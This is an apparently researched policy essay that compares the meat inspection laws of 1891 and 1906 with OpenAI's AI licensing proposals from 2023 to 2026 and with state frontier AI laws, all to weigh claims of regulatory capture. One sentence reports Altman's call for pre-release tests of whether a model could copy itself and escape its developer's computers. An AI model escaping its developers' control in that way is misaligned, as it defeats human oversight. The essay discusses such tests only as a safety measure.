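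The Act of March 1891 required inspectors to examine animals for export before and after slaughter, and it made the same service available for meat going to other states, all at taxpayers' expense. Most countries lifted their bans on American meat, though Germany soon found new ways to protect its farmers, and exports recovered to $114 million by 1900. For meat sold at home, the law worked like a voluntary government test. A packer could sell without the inspection stamp, but Newman reports that the stamp added an eighth to a quarter of a cent to the price.

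Big plants got most of the inspectors. In the year to June 1894, inspectors worked at only 46 slaughterhouses in 17 cities, according to the Bureau of Animal Industry, and these plants handled most of the meat shipped to other states or abroad.

Inspection soon cost the packers money. When an inspector condemned a diseased animal, the company lost the carcass, while a smaller competitor with no inspector could sell similar meat. The packers tried to recover their losses by secretly selling condemned meat to Americans. In 1895 the secretary of agriculture, J. Sterling Morton, got Congress to punish anyone who shipped such meat between states. A department that existed to serve the packers would probably not have sought this law.

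### From *The Jungle* to the 1906 Act

By 1904 federal inspectors were checking about three-quarters of the animals that the big packers killed. But inspection under the law stopped at the slaughtering floor. Nobody from the government watched packers turn carcasses into sausage or canned beef, although the cans could carry a federal label.

Upton Sinclair, a socialist writer, went to Chicago in 1904 to write about its packinghouse workers. His novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described workers who fell into cooking vats, poisoned rats in the meat, and inspectors who ignored diseased animals. By one estimate, more than a million people had read it by the end of the year. Meat sales fell. Sinclair later wrote that he had wanted readers to sympathize with the workers, but they had reacted to the state of their food instead.

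President Theodore Roosevelt asked the Department of Agriculture to check Sinclair's claims. The department reported finding no poisoned rats and accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation. It also admitted that a shortage of money had kept inspectors from fully applying the law. But the department was investigating its own staff, and Roosevelt also sent two outsiders, labor commissioner Charles Neill and reformer James Reynolds. They described rotten wooden tables, bloody aprons and workers who spat on floors where meat was lying.

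The packers replied that Neill and Reynolds knew nothing about the business and that ordinary slaughter had shocked them. Newman agrees, and suspects that the two men told Roosevelt what he wanted to hear to advance their careers. This may explain some of the report's tone. But they needed little experience in meatpacking to see that putting food on a floor where men spit was unsanitary.

In May, Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana introduced a bill to require inspection of all meat sold across state lines, from the live animal to the can. It let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules for plants, required a date on canned meat and charged the packers for the inspectors. The Senate passed it on 25 May without opposition.

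The packers had more influence in the House, where James Wadsworth, a wealthy rancher from New York, and William Lorimer, a Chicago political boss, controlled the agriculture committee. Lorimer promised that the committee would never approve Beveridge's bill. The two men worked with Louis Swift and Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Morris & Co., on a version friendlier to the packers, and then held hearings on it.

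Roosevelt sent the Neill-Reynolds report to Congress on 4 June. In his message, printed in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (1906), he wrote that satisfactory inspection was impossible under the existing law, and that unless Congress extended inspection to every stage of processing, he would feel compelled to keep inspection labels off canned meat. The threat was serious because the label had helped reopen European markets.

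Wilson, speaking for the big packers, told the committee that they had no objection to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them." He also complained that small firms had "a tremendous advantage" in selling meat because they had no inspection costs and lost nothing to condemnation, and he wanted Congress to end that advantage.

Wilson's statement to Congress is good evidence of motive, because he said openly that he wanted a rule to raise his competitors' costs. But he was asking for small firms to bear costs that large ones already bore, some of which came from throwing away diseased meat. A firm that could sell such meat had an advantage that the public had no reason to protect. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would do the opposite of what Wilson requested, since it would apply only to the largest developers.

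The House version also let packers challenge the department's decisions in federal court. Roosevelt objected to this clause, and the House dropped it. The Senate accepted the House's position on payment and dates, and Roosevelt signed the bill on 30 June.

| Issue | What the large packers wanted | The 1906 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of inspection | Taxpayers pay | Taxpayers pay, with $3 million a year |
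| Dates on canned meat | No dates | No dates |
| Challenges to the department in court | A right to sue | No such right in the text |
| Sanitary rules for plants | "Reasonable" rules | Rules set by the Department of Agriculture |
| Small firms selling across state lines | Inspection for all | Inspection for all |

The packers won most of what they asked for, but they also got a much stronger regulator. The department's inspection budget had never before exceeded $800,000. Some people doubted that the inspectors would use their new powers. *In Roosevelt's Name We Bust Trusts* (Junod, 2005) reproduces a cartoon of the time in which tiny inspectors stand in a row inspecting one another while the "Beef Trust," the popular name for the big packers, hides bribes behind its back.

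### Kolko's reading and Newman's

Kolko used meat inspection as a major example in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), a book about Progressive Era reform published two years before his history of the railroads. He pointed out that the campaign for federal inspection began about twenty years before *The Jungle*, and that the big packers helped start it because they had the most to lose in European markets. He argued that the 1906 bill could not have passed so easily if these powerful companies had really opposed it.

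Kolko also cited evidence from after the law passed. In August 1906 the secretary of agriculture promised the packers the strictest inspection on earth, and the minutes of the meeting record loud applause. Swift and other large companies bought advertisements praising the Act. George Perkins, a partner of the banker J. P. Morgan, wrote to Morgan that the packers would be able to use the government's certificate all over the world. Kolko concluded that the packers were "warm friends of regulation," especially when it mostly affected their small competitors.

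But once the law had passed, the packers could not stop it and had good reason to advertise it, so their praise does not show that they had wanted it. They also fought the Bureau of Animal Industry in 1884, which is hard to reconcile with Kolko's claim that they had led the campaign for reform. Perkins expected meat exports to grow, but they fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914. Newman attributes the fall to *The Jungle*, while Azzam and Anderson think that Americans were eating so much meat that little was left to sell abroad.

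Newman accepts much of Kolko's evidence but argues that the packers were mainly reacting to other people's proposals. European farmers, local butchers, ranchers, dairy farmers, and veterinarians seeking government jobs all wanted laws that would hurt the packers. The packers rewrote the hostile bills until they could accept them and, preferably, profit from them. Newman found no instance of them lobbying for a government-enforced cartel in 1906. Campbell's 1890 changes and the 1906 House hearings fit this account.

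Unlike Kolko's view that the packers had wanted federal control all along, Newman's version explains why they fought the Beveridge bill so hard. It also means that a company's praise for a law may show only that its lobbyists have already removed the parts it most disliked. Newman still thinks both laws rewarded the big packers at the public's expense.

He is less convincing on the reformers, who he says wanted secure government jobs and fame. One of his examples is Florence Kelley, who drafted an Illinois factory law in 1893 and then became the state's chief factory inspector. Her appointment doesn't show that she wanted the law in order to get the job. Carpenter and Moss made the same objection to economists who infer a law's purpose from who gained by it.

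### What happened to the small packers

Newman describes three ways in which the 1906 Act hurt small packers. The first was the shortage of inspectors. A plant could not sell meat in other states without an inspector, and the department could refuse to send one if it thought the plant was too small to justify the expense.

Suppose an inspector costs $1,000 a year. That is one cent per animal at a plant that kills 100,000 animals a year, and a dollar per animal at a plant that kills 1,000. If taxpayers pay for an inspector at both plants, the small one receives a hundred times as much subsidy per animal. But an official with a limited budget would rather send an inspector to the large plant, where he can check a hundred times as many animals. Being refused an inspector had the same effect on a small company as losing a licence. A trade journal warned in September 1906 that the department now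 had the power to ruin such companies.

New sanitary rules were also expensive. A packer told investigators in 1910 that small companies had to rebuild their plants and buy separate machines for jobs they had previously done with one. The big packers had more modern buildings and needed fewer changes. Finally, small firms now lost the meat that inspectors condemned, as large ones had since the 1890s. A commission of doctors and veterinarians found that the department could relax several of its rules on condemning meat without endangering consumers.

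Newman reports that the number of packers selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. This is his most striking evidence of entrenchment, but other figures make it hard to interpret. The Bureau of Animal Industry inspected 163 plants in 58 cities in the year that ended on the day Roosevelt signed the Act, and 708 plants in 186 cities the following year. The six largest packers had major plants in fewer than thirty places, so most of the newly inspected plants must have belonged to other companies.

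The two sets of figures could both be right if one counts companies and the other counts plants, since a company could own several. Alternatively, many small plants may have gained an inspector in 1907 and given up interstate trade by 1910 because the other costs were too high. But if Newman's figure for 1906 counts plants and his figure for 1910 counts companies, the decline was much smaller than it looks.

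Packers that could not meet the federal rules could also stay in business by selling only within their own state, because the Act did not cover those sales. They did lose their customers in other states. Even in 1944, federal inspection covered only 68% of American meat.

The meat industry estimated that the Act had added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat, about a quarter of the total price. At that rate, a person who ate 87 pounds of beef a year, the average in the 1880s, would have paid at least $2.60 more. The $3 million inspection budget came to less than four cents per American, so almost all of the increase would have had to come from rebuilt plants and condemned meat. That is possible, but the estimate came from companies that disliked those costs, and meat prices had been rising since before the Act because the population was growing and cattle were scarce.

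Newman also notes that Armour & Co.'s profits rose from 6% of its net worth in 1906 to more than 9% in 1910. But meat sales collapsed in 1906, the year *The Jungle* was published, so some of the rise was probably a recovery that would have happened anyway.

### Did the packers capture the bureau?

Olmstead and Rhode find little evidence that any industry captured the Bureau of Animal Industry before the Second World War. They argue that the bureau often influenced industry instead, as business leaders came to support it after they saw how disease control helped productivity and trade.

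The bureau's early record supports them. In September 1886, investigators found contagious pleuropneumonia, a serious cattle disease, in Chicago's distillery sheds, where dairymen kept thousands of cows. The dairymen wanted compensation for any cows they lost, many people in the beef trade denied the disease existed, and city and state officials kept changing their minds. The bureau kept pressing for the infected herds to be destroyed, and some former opponents came to support giving it more power.

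The bureau later imposed heavy costs on several powerful industries. From 1889 it made railroads carry southern cattle in separate cars, because they could infect northern herds with Texas fever. Soon after 1900 it put three-quarters of the country under restrictions against three parasitic diseases, and it told railroads which chemicals to clean their cars with. In the 1920s its agents began testing cattle on nearly every farm for tuberculosis. Federal and state officials ordered the slaughter of more than four million animals, and Iowa imposed martial law to put down riots against the program.

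The tuberculosis campaign benefited people as well as cattle, because people can catch the disease from infected animals, mainly by drinking raw milk. Newman accepts that the bureau reduced tuberculosis in cattle, but he argues that even without the bureau, home freezers and slaughterhouses closer to farms would have made animal diseases less dangerous. Freezing kills the worms that cause trichinosis, but it does not reliably kill tuberculosis bacteria, and it would not have helped children who drank fresh milk.

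There were also good reasons not to leave the problem to farmers and packers. An infected cow can look healthy for months, and an owner who suspects disease has a motive to sell her quickly. A butcher can hide the signs when cutting up a carcass. Olmstead and Rhode add that lawsuits could not have solved the problem, because a farmer whose herd fell ill could rarely prove where the disease had come from.

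Their evidence is weaker on meat inspection itself. The bureau's greatest successes were on farms and railroads, where it faced ranchers, dairymen and shippers who disagreed with one another. In the packinghouses, it dealt every day with a few large companies that wanted its stamp. Morton's fight over condemned meat suggests that it could act independently there too, but the department's defensive report on *The Jungle* suggests that it also had a stake in the packers' reputation. Neither episode shows that the inspectors helped the packers in ways that harmed the public.

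### The law or refrigeration?

Large companies dominated meatpacking after 1906, but four of them already produced two-thirds of the country's dressed beef in 1888, before federal meat inspection began. Their dominance must have come from refrigerated cars, branch houses and large-scale slaughter.

The number of meatpacking plants did not closely follow the inspection laws. The country had 872 slaughtering and packing establishments in 1879 and 1,367 in 1889, an increase of more than half in the decade when the Chicago packers rose. By 1899 the number had fallen to 1,080. Newman links the decline to the 1891 law, but that law did not require inspection of meat sold domestically, and the 1890s also brought a severe depression. Kolko reported that the number of companies then rose by 52% between 1899 and 1909, to about 1,640 if he was using the same count. Because that period begins seven years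 before the 1906 Act, some companies may have closed after the Act passed, but it is hard to see how it emptied the industry if there were still so many more companies in 1909 than in 1899.

If the Act had helped the big packers push out their rivals, the big packers' share of slaughter should have jumped soon afterwards. The federal Bureau of Corporations put that share at about 45% in 1905. Azzam and Anderson's figures start in 1909 and include plants without federal inspection. They cover the five largest firms until 1918 and the four largest after that.

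| Year | Share of cattle slaughter | Share of hog slaughter |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 36% | 34% |
| 1912 | 38% | 34% |
| 1914 | 40% | 36% |
| 1916 | 47% | 39% |
| 1918 | 55% | 45% |
| 1920 | 49% | 42% |
| 1930 | 48% | 38% |
| 1950 | 36% | 41% |
| 1960 | 24% | 35% |

The 1905 figure covers six firms and may use a different total, so it does not prove that the share fell after the Act. But the figures show no jump, and the share of cattle rose by only two percentage points between 1909 and 1912. Most of the increase came during the First World War.

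Newman argues that the Act made the war more profitable for the big packers because it limited competition while foreign demand soared. Meat exports rose from $68 million in 1914 to $698 million in 1919. He also reports that the Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919. His explanation is plausible because a plant without an inspector could not export. But governments buying food for armies would probably have turned to the largest suppliers anyway, so the law may have strengthened an advantage that the packers had mainly because of their size.

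That advantage did not last. The packers signed an agreement with the government in 1920 to sell their stockyards and stay out of several other businesses, but Azzam and Anderson write that some historians doubt it had much immediate effect. Refrigerated trucks did more, because they let independent packers slaughter cattle near the ranches and send the meat to distant cities without a fleet of rail cars. Grocery chains began buying directly from these smaller packers, which made the branch houses less useful. By 1960 the four largest firms slaughtered only 24% of the country's cattle, although federal inspection had continued throughout.

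Federal beef grading, which was separate from inspection, also helped small packers. The government had offered to grade beef for quality since the 1920s and made grading compulsory during the Second World War. Armour and Swift had spent heavily on brands that assured shoppers of what they were getting, and a federal grade let an unknown packer offer a similar assurance. An inspection stamp can help a newcomer in the same way, but only if the government has enough inspectors to provide it.

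## OpenAI's licensing proposal and its later positions, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Durbin told a Senate hearing on AI that he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them." The big meatpackers had done something similar in 1906, when their manager told a House committee that they would accept any number of federal inspectors as long as taxpayers paid for them. At the 2023 hearing, OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier, asked for more regulation than any other company. Over the next three years it kept asking for federal rules but stopped asking for licensing.

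### What Altman told the Senate

The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records testimony from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Besides the licensing agency, Altman wanted safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He also wanted outside experts to audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

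Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, which nobody can produce without a licence, and asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business. Altman agreed that it should. He was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". A developer that only has to register can go ahead without waiting for approval.

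Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold was the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but that he would have preferred to judge a model by what it could do, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. Startups, independent researchers and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would come under lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems, not for anything that existing models could do.

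OpenAI's best model, GPT-4, would therefore have needed no licence, which is a little like the grandfather clause that helped existing truckers in 1935. But a competitor could also have sold an equally capable model without a licence, so the exemption would not have protected OpenAI the way certificates protected those truckers.

Senator Peter Welch recalled that Congress had created a commission when the railroads were "running rampant over the interest of farmers", and asked what could go wrong with a new agency for AI. Altman answered that the United States might fall behind China, and that the rules might create a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't." He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture. Senator Josh Hawley thought federal agencies were usually captured, and suggested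 letting people sue AI companies instead.

Altman himself had described the strategy of raising rivals' costs to the Senate and asked senators to avoid it. That counts against the idea that he was pursuing it, although a shrewd lobbyist might say the same thing to avoid suspicion.

Two of Altman's other answers are more useful to his critics. When Senator Cory Booker worried that a few companies would control AI, Altman replied that only a few could afford to train the most advanced models, and that one benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch. A regulator who agreed would have little reason to welcome new companies. Kennedy also asked whether Altman was qualified to run the agency. Altman said that he loved his current job but would happily recommend people. The railroad director Charles Francis Adams Jr. had reportedly written in 1884 that everything depended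 on the men inside the commission. Altman was only answering a question, but a company that helps choose its regulators can worry less about the wording of the law.

IBM opposed a new agency. Montgomery wanted existing regulators to control risky uses of AI, such as its use in elections, and on licensing said only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. The large companies at the hearing therefore disagreed about the main proposal, much as railroads and shippers had disagreed among themselves in the 1880s.

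### The scholarly case for licensing

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest academic argument of the time for regulating general-purpose models that might threaten public safety, for example by enabling an amateur to make a biological weapon.

They gave three reasons for treating these models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them. Once a model is in wide use, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse. The model's capabilities can also spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. These arguments are also an answer to Hawley, because a court can make a company pay for bad medical advice, but a judgment years after a biological attack would come too late to prevent it.

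Anderljung and colleagues concluded that the government needed a process for writing safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. One option for enforcement was to require a licence to release a model, and perhaps to train one. Another was a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations. The proposed standards included risk assessments, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release. A company could accept nearly all of this without accepting licensing, and that was roughly OpenAI's position by June 2026.

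They also warned that overregulation could stifle innovation and said they were targeting only "resource-intensive" projects. That limit protects small firms, but it might not last. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with a compute threshold and then refining it, because better data and algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing power. Altman likewise told Ossoff that the threshold might have to come down.

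Suppose that a model with a certain dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, and that the cost halves every year. After three years it costs $12.5 million, which a startup could raise. If the licensing threshold is based on the ability, the startup now needs a licence. A conscientious regulator would want to base it on the ability, because the danger is the same however little the model cost. A licence meant for large developers could therefore come to apply to startups, even if nobody planned to exclude them.

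Four of the 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two gave Google DeepMind and one gave Microsoft. Critics might see the industry's influence in this, although most of the others came from universities and policy institutes and, according to a note in the paper, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim.

### Spectrum licences and pirate radio

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Writing for Brookings in 2024, he called a licence "an act of exclusion" and predicted that licensing AI would enrich the incumbents. The government originally expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices and fair competition in return for their licences, but over time the industry got these obligations weakened or removed. In Wheeler's account, the licences gave companies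 economic power, which they turned into political power.

Wheeler had run the system he described, so his account deserves some weight. But the government has to limit the number of broadcasters because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and nothing comparable limits the number of AI developers. An AI licence would become a scarce asset only if the test was hard to pass or the agency was slow. That is possible, since trucking certificates became valuable even though there was no physical limit on the number of trucking companies.

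Wheeler also thought licensing would not work, because people could already download open models such as Meta's LLaMA and adapt them to any purpose. He compared this to pirate radio, recalling a station the FCC had shut down that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He also quoted a claim in a leaked Google email that one person with "a beefy laptop" could now do in an evening what had once required a major research organization.

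That comparison leaves out the cost of the original model. A person with a laptop could adapt LLaMA because Meta had already paid to train it. A licence requirement that covered Meta would therefore control the supply of new open models, which worried their supporters. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, that nobody who develops a general-purpose model can guarantee what other people will do with it. If a regulator demanded proof of safety, he argued, developers would have to keep their models to themselves, and only a few large companies would have full access to the most powerful ones.

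The licence Altman described would be especially hard on open models, because the agency could revoke it. A company can turn off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have copied.

His promise to exempt open models answers this objection only for the weaker ones. If the most powerful open models could help someone make a biological weapon, supporters of licensing can reply that the rule is meant to stop their release. The dispute then depends on how dangerous the models are. If the danger is real, a rule that blocks their release could reduce competition and still serve the public, and by the definition used here it would not be capture.

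Wheeler wanted to keep Altman's regulator and his safety standards but drop the licence. The standards would govern effects and leave the design to the developer. The FCC had regulated the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo this way, requiring its weak radio signal to stay within limits. Wheeler wanted the standards to apply to everyone, which would deal with the risks from small models but also impose compliance costs on startups that Altman's threshold would have exempted.

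### The comparison with drug approval

At the hearing, Marcus proposed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for drugs. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose model showed how an honest FDA could favor established firms, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government decides whether to license the product based partly on the results.

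Carpenter and Ezell found that AI fitted the drug approval system badly. Developers keep updating their models and other companies connect them to their own software, so the product that needs approval is harder to define than a pill with fixed contents. Nobody can put a reliable probability on the worst harms from AI, as drug trials can for side effects, and those harms may spread to people who never used the model. Many companies also help to build and deploy an AI system, and it is not obvious which of them should apply for approval.

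They did not rule out licensing, but thought that governments could first learn from milder regulation and better tests. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites their work, was more optimistic about licensing. It recommended that, after some preparatory work, the government seriously consider a system with one approval before a large training run and another before release.

Carpenter's earlier model suggests that the tests' weakness affects competition as well as safety. If tests reveal little about a new AI model, the regulator will probably rely more on its experience with the developer, which gives OpenAI an advantage over a newcomer even if nobody intends it.

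### Brussels and Sacramento

In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had also lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften a draft of the EU's AI Act. Officials were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with heavy obligations. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Under that approach, most of the obligations would fall on businesses that used the model for sensitive purposes such as hiring, many of them smaller than OpenAI.

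About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. The version that the European Parliament adopted in June gave general-purpose models separate duties, though it is hard to know how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed.

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. It was not a licensing law, but it put regulatory pressure on the developers Altman had told Welch should face it. OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should deal with these risks. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized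 any provision of the bill, and that companies could not avoid it by leaving the state because it would apply to any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Kwon's preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's testimony, since Altman had asked Congress for a national agency. But Congress was not close to creating one, so defeating the California bill left developers with no binding rule. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal had complained of industries that say they favor rules, "but not those rules," though he added that the witnesses seemed different.

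OpenAI tried to weaken one of these laws and stop the other, although both would have imposed costs on anyone trying to build a competing model. They would also have imposed costs on OpenAI, which apparently cared more about avoiding those than about burdening its rivals.

### From approval to preemption

By the time Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, the discussion had shifted from controlling AI to building it faster. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance. A report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* said that Altman now thought it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. He may have meant a rule for every model, which he had also opposed in 2023, but a licence for the most capable models is still a form of government approval before release. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows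 the industry closely, guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the mood in Washington.

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI set out a full proposal, the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models but couldn't block them. OpenAI also wanted developers to publish safety frameworks, hire independent auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In 2023 Altman had proposed an agency that could close his company, but in the new proposal OpenAI warned against relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper."

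The change makes a large difference to newcomers. Suppose CAISI has a six-month backlog and the law gives it 60 days for each evaluation. A startup with a finished model would have to wait six months for its first sale under a licence, but could release the model after 60 days under OpenAI's framework. The framework would therefore do much less than a licence to protect incumbents, and much less to stop a dangerous model. Fatima Faisal Khan, who wrote the institute's analysis, suggested giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline, which would be a compromise between the two.

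OpenAI asked for more than the White House had ordered that week. By Khan's account, the president's order relied on voluntary reviews before release, whereas OpenAI wanted mandatory ones. OpenAI also wanted a civilian agency in charge, while the order gave the job to the National Security Agency, as SiliconANGLE reported in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). A company that only wanted to be left alone could have praised the order without asking for more.

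OpenAI promised that its framework would not lock "today's industry structure into law." Khan called this promise "asserted rather than engineered" because OpenAI had not said where the threshold would be or who would pay for compliance. She warned that the audits and evaluations could impose costs on startups just as they try to join the leaders.

This cost might be small compared with the other costs of joining them. If a newcomer spends $1 billion on training and $10 million on audits and evaluations, the rule adds 1% to its costs. A company that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $10 million. Delay is the greater threat to a well-funded newcomer, and OpenAI's deadline limits how long that delay can last.

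Khan's concerns about who would write the tests are harder to answer. OpenAI wanted CAISI to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, using the leading developers' data and methods worked out with them. This would give those developers a large say in what counts as dangerous. CAISI would also have to hire people from the same companies, and OpenAI proposed no cooling-off periods or conflict-of-interest rules. Developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Khan suggested that the government could do the assessments itself, since only about five companies were working at the frontier.

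Khan also noticed that OpenAI asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could work together on safety, and she read this as a request for protection from antitrust law. Companies already have some protection when they share information about cyberattacks, but OpenAI also wanted to share evaluation methods and best practices. Khan thought competitors could use meetings on these topics to agree on when to release their models. The railroads' request for legal pooling raised a similar worry, although OpenAI did not ask to share revenue or fix prices.

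Preemption was a prominent part of OpenAI's proposal. Congress would copy the main requirements of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, a process OpenAI called "reverse federalism", and then bar the states from regulating the same risks. Khan objected mainly to the timing, because Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and find enough qualified assessors. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come once the federal framework was in place, but it also wanted mandatory evaluations to wait until CAISI was ready, so a federal statute could replace the state laws long before the evaluations began.

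In the meantime, OpenAI encouraged states to pass laws that mirrored one another until they amounted to a national standard. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, set out this position in July 2026 in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted the laws to require published safety assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these elements and thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

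This was a considerable change, since two years earlier OpenAI had opposed a California safety law partly because it was a state law. There are good reasons to want uniform laws. Making a developer report the same incident in twenty different formats does not improve safety, and Lehane argued that a patchwork of laws would be hardest on startups. But if every state has to copy the others, none can try out stricter rules, such as a power to block a dangerous model.

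### What a company seeking a barrier would have done

OpenAI's proposals only partly matched the licence design that a company trying to keep out competitors would have preferred.

| Design choice | What would keep newcomers out | OpenAI in May 2023 | OpenAI in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Startups as well as giants | Developers of models above a high threshold | Nobody |
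| If the regulator is slow | The newcomer waits | The newcomer waits | The newcomer can release its model |
| Who shapes the tests | The leading companies | A broad range of experts and organizations | CAISI, with the leading companies |

Such a company would also have kept pushing for the licence, but OpenAI had abandoned the proposal by 2026, after opposing a bill that covered only the most expensive models. Its later record looks more like that of the packers in Newman's account, who revised other people's bills until they found them acceptable. Its support for preemption resembles the railroads' preference, in Kolko's account, for one federal regulator over many state legislatures.

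This does not settle what Altman wanted in 2023. GPT-4 was then widely considered the best model available, so OpenAI had the most to gain from slowing everyone behind it. Once competitors had caught up, a licence could delay OpenAI's own releases as easily as theirs. OpenAI could have wanted the barrier in 2023 and dropped the idea when it stopped being useful. The exemption for small firms is weak evidence against this, because the newcomers most likely to threaten OpenAI had enough money to cross the threshold and would have needed a licence.

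Altman may also have meant what he said. Marcus, who had come to the hearing to criticize the industry, told the senators that Altman's fear was obvious to someone sitting next to him. Or Altman may have expected that Congress would not act, in which case he gave up nothing by calling for licensing and won the senators' praise. The public record is consistent with all of these explanations.

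## Compute and revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation should fall on the few leading developers and spare startups. Legislators have since mostly written their laws that way, identifying the leading developers by a compute threshold, a test of the company's size, or both.

### Six laws and bills

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. Unless the developer successfully contests this presumption, it must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties don't depend on revenue, so a startup whose model exceeds the threshold has the same duties as Google.

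California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same figure President Biden had used in an executive order (Foley & Lardner, 2024). Training also had to cost more than $100 million. According to the bill's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have needed to be able to shut a model down completely before they began training it. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without waiting for official approval, but outside auditors would have checked their compliance every year. Fines would have been a percentage of the model's computing cost, according to National Law Review.

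SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) describes the law's two tiers. Every company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law's fines apply only to these larger companies.

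New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cost over $100 million, along with some smaller models trained on the larger models' output, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the test for large developers with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

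The new test changed which developers have the full set of duties. For example, a young lab with $200 million in revenue that spends $150 million on computing to train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have had all the duties under the original law, but it escapes most of them under the amended one. A software company with $20 billion in revenue that trains a similar model for $60 million would have been exempt and now has to comply.

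Illinois adopted California's thresholds and added an annual independent audit from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and followed its own framework. The law firm Akerman compared this to securities regulation, because the state makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge the models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result. These rules meet part of Khan's objection to OpenAI's federal plan, under which developers would choose and pay their own auditors.

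Illinois and New York come closest to licensing in their filing requirements. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule and can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file. Neither state has to approve the statement, so this is registration, not licensing.

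The Massachusetts Senate attached AI rules to a $575 million economic development bill in July 2026 (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explained that the Senate's version would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, which goes further than checking a company's compliance. The House version has no such rules. A committee from both chambers has been negotiating since 30 July, and the bill dies if the committee doesn't reach an agreement by 5 January 2027.

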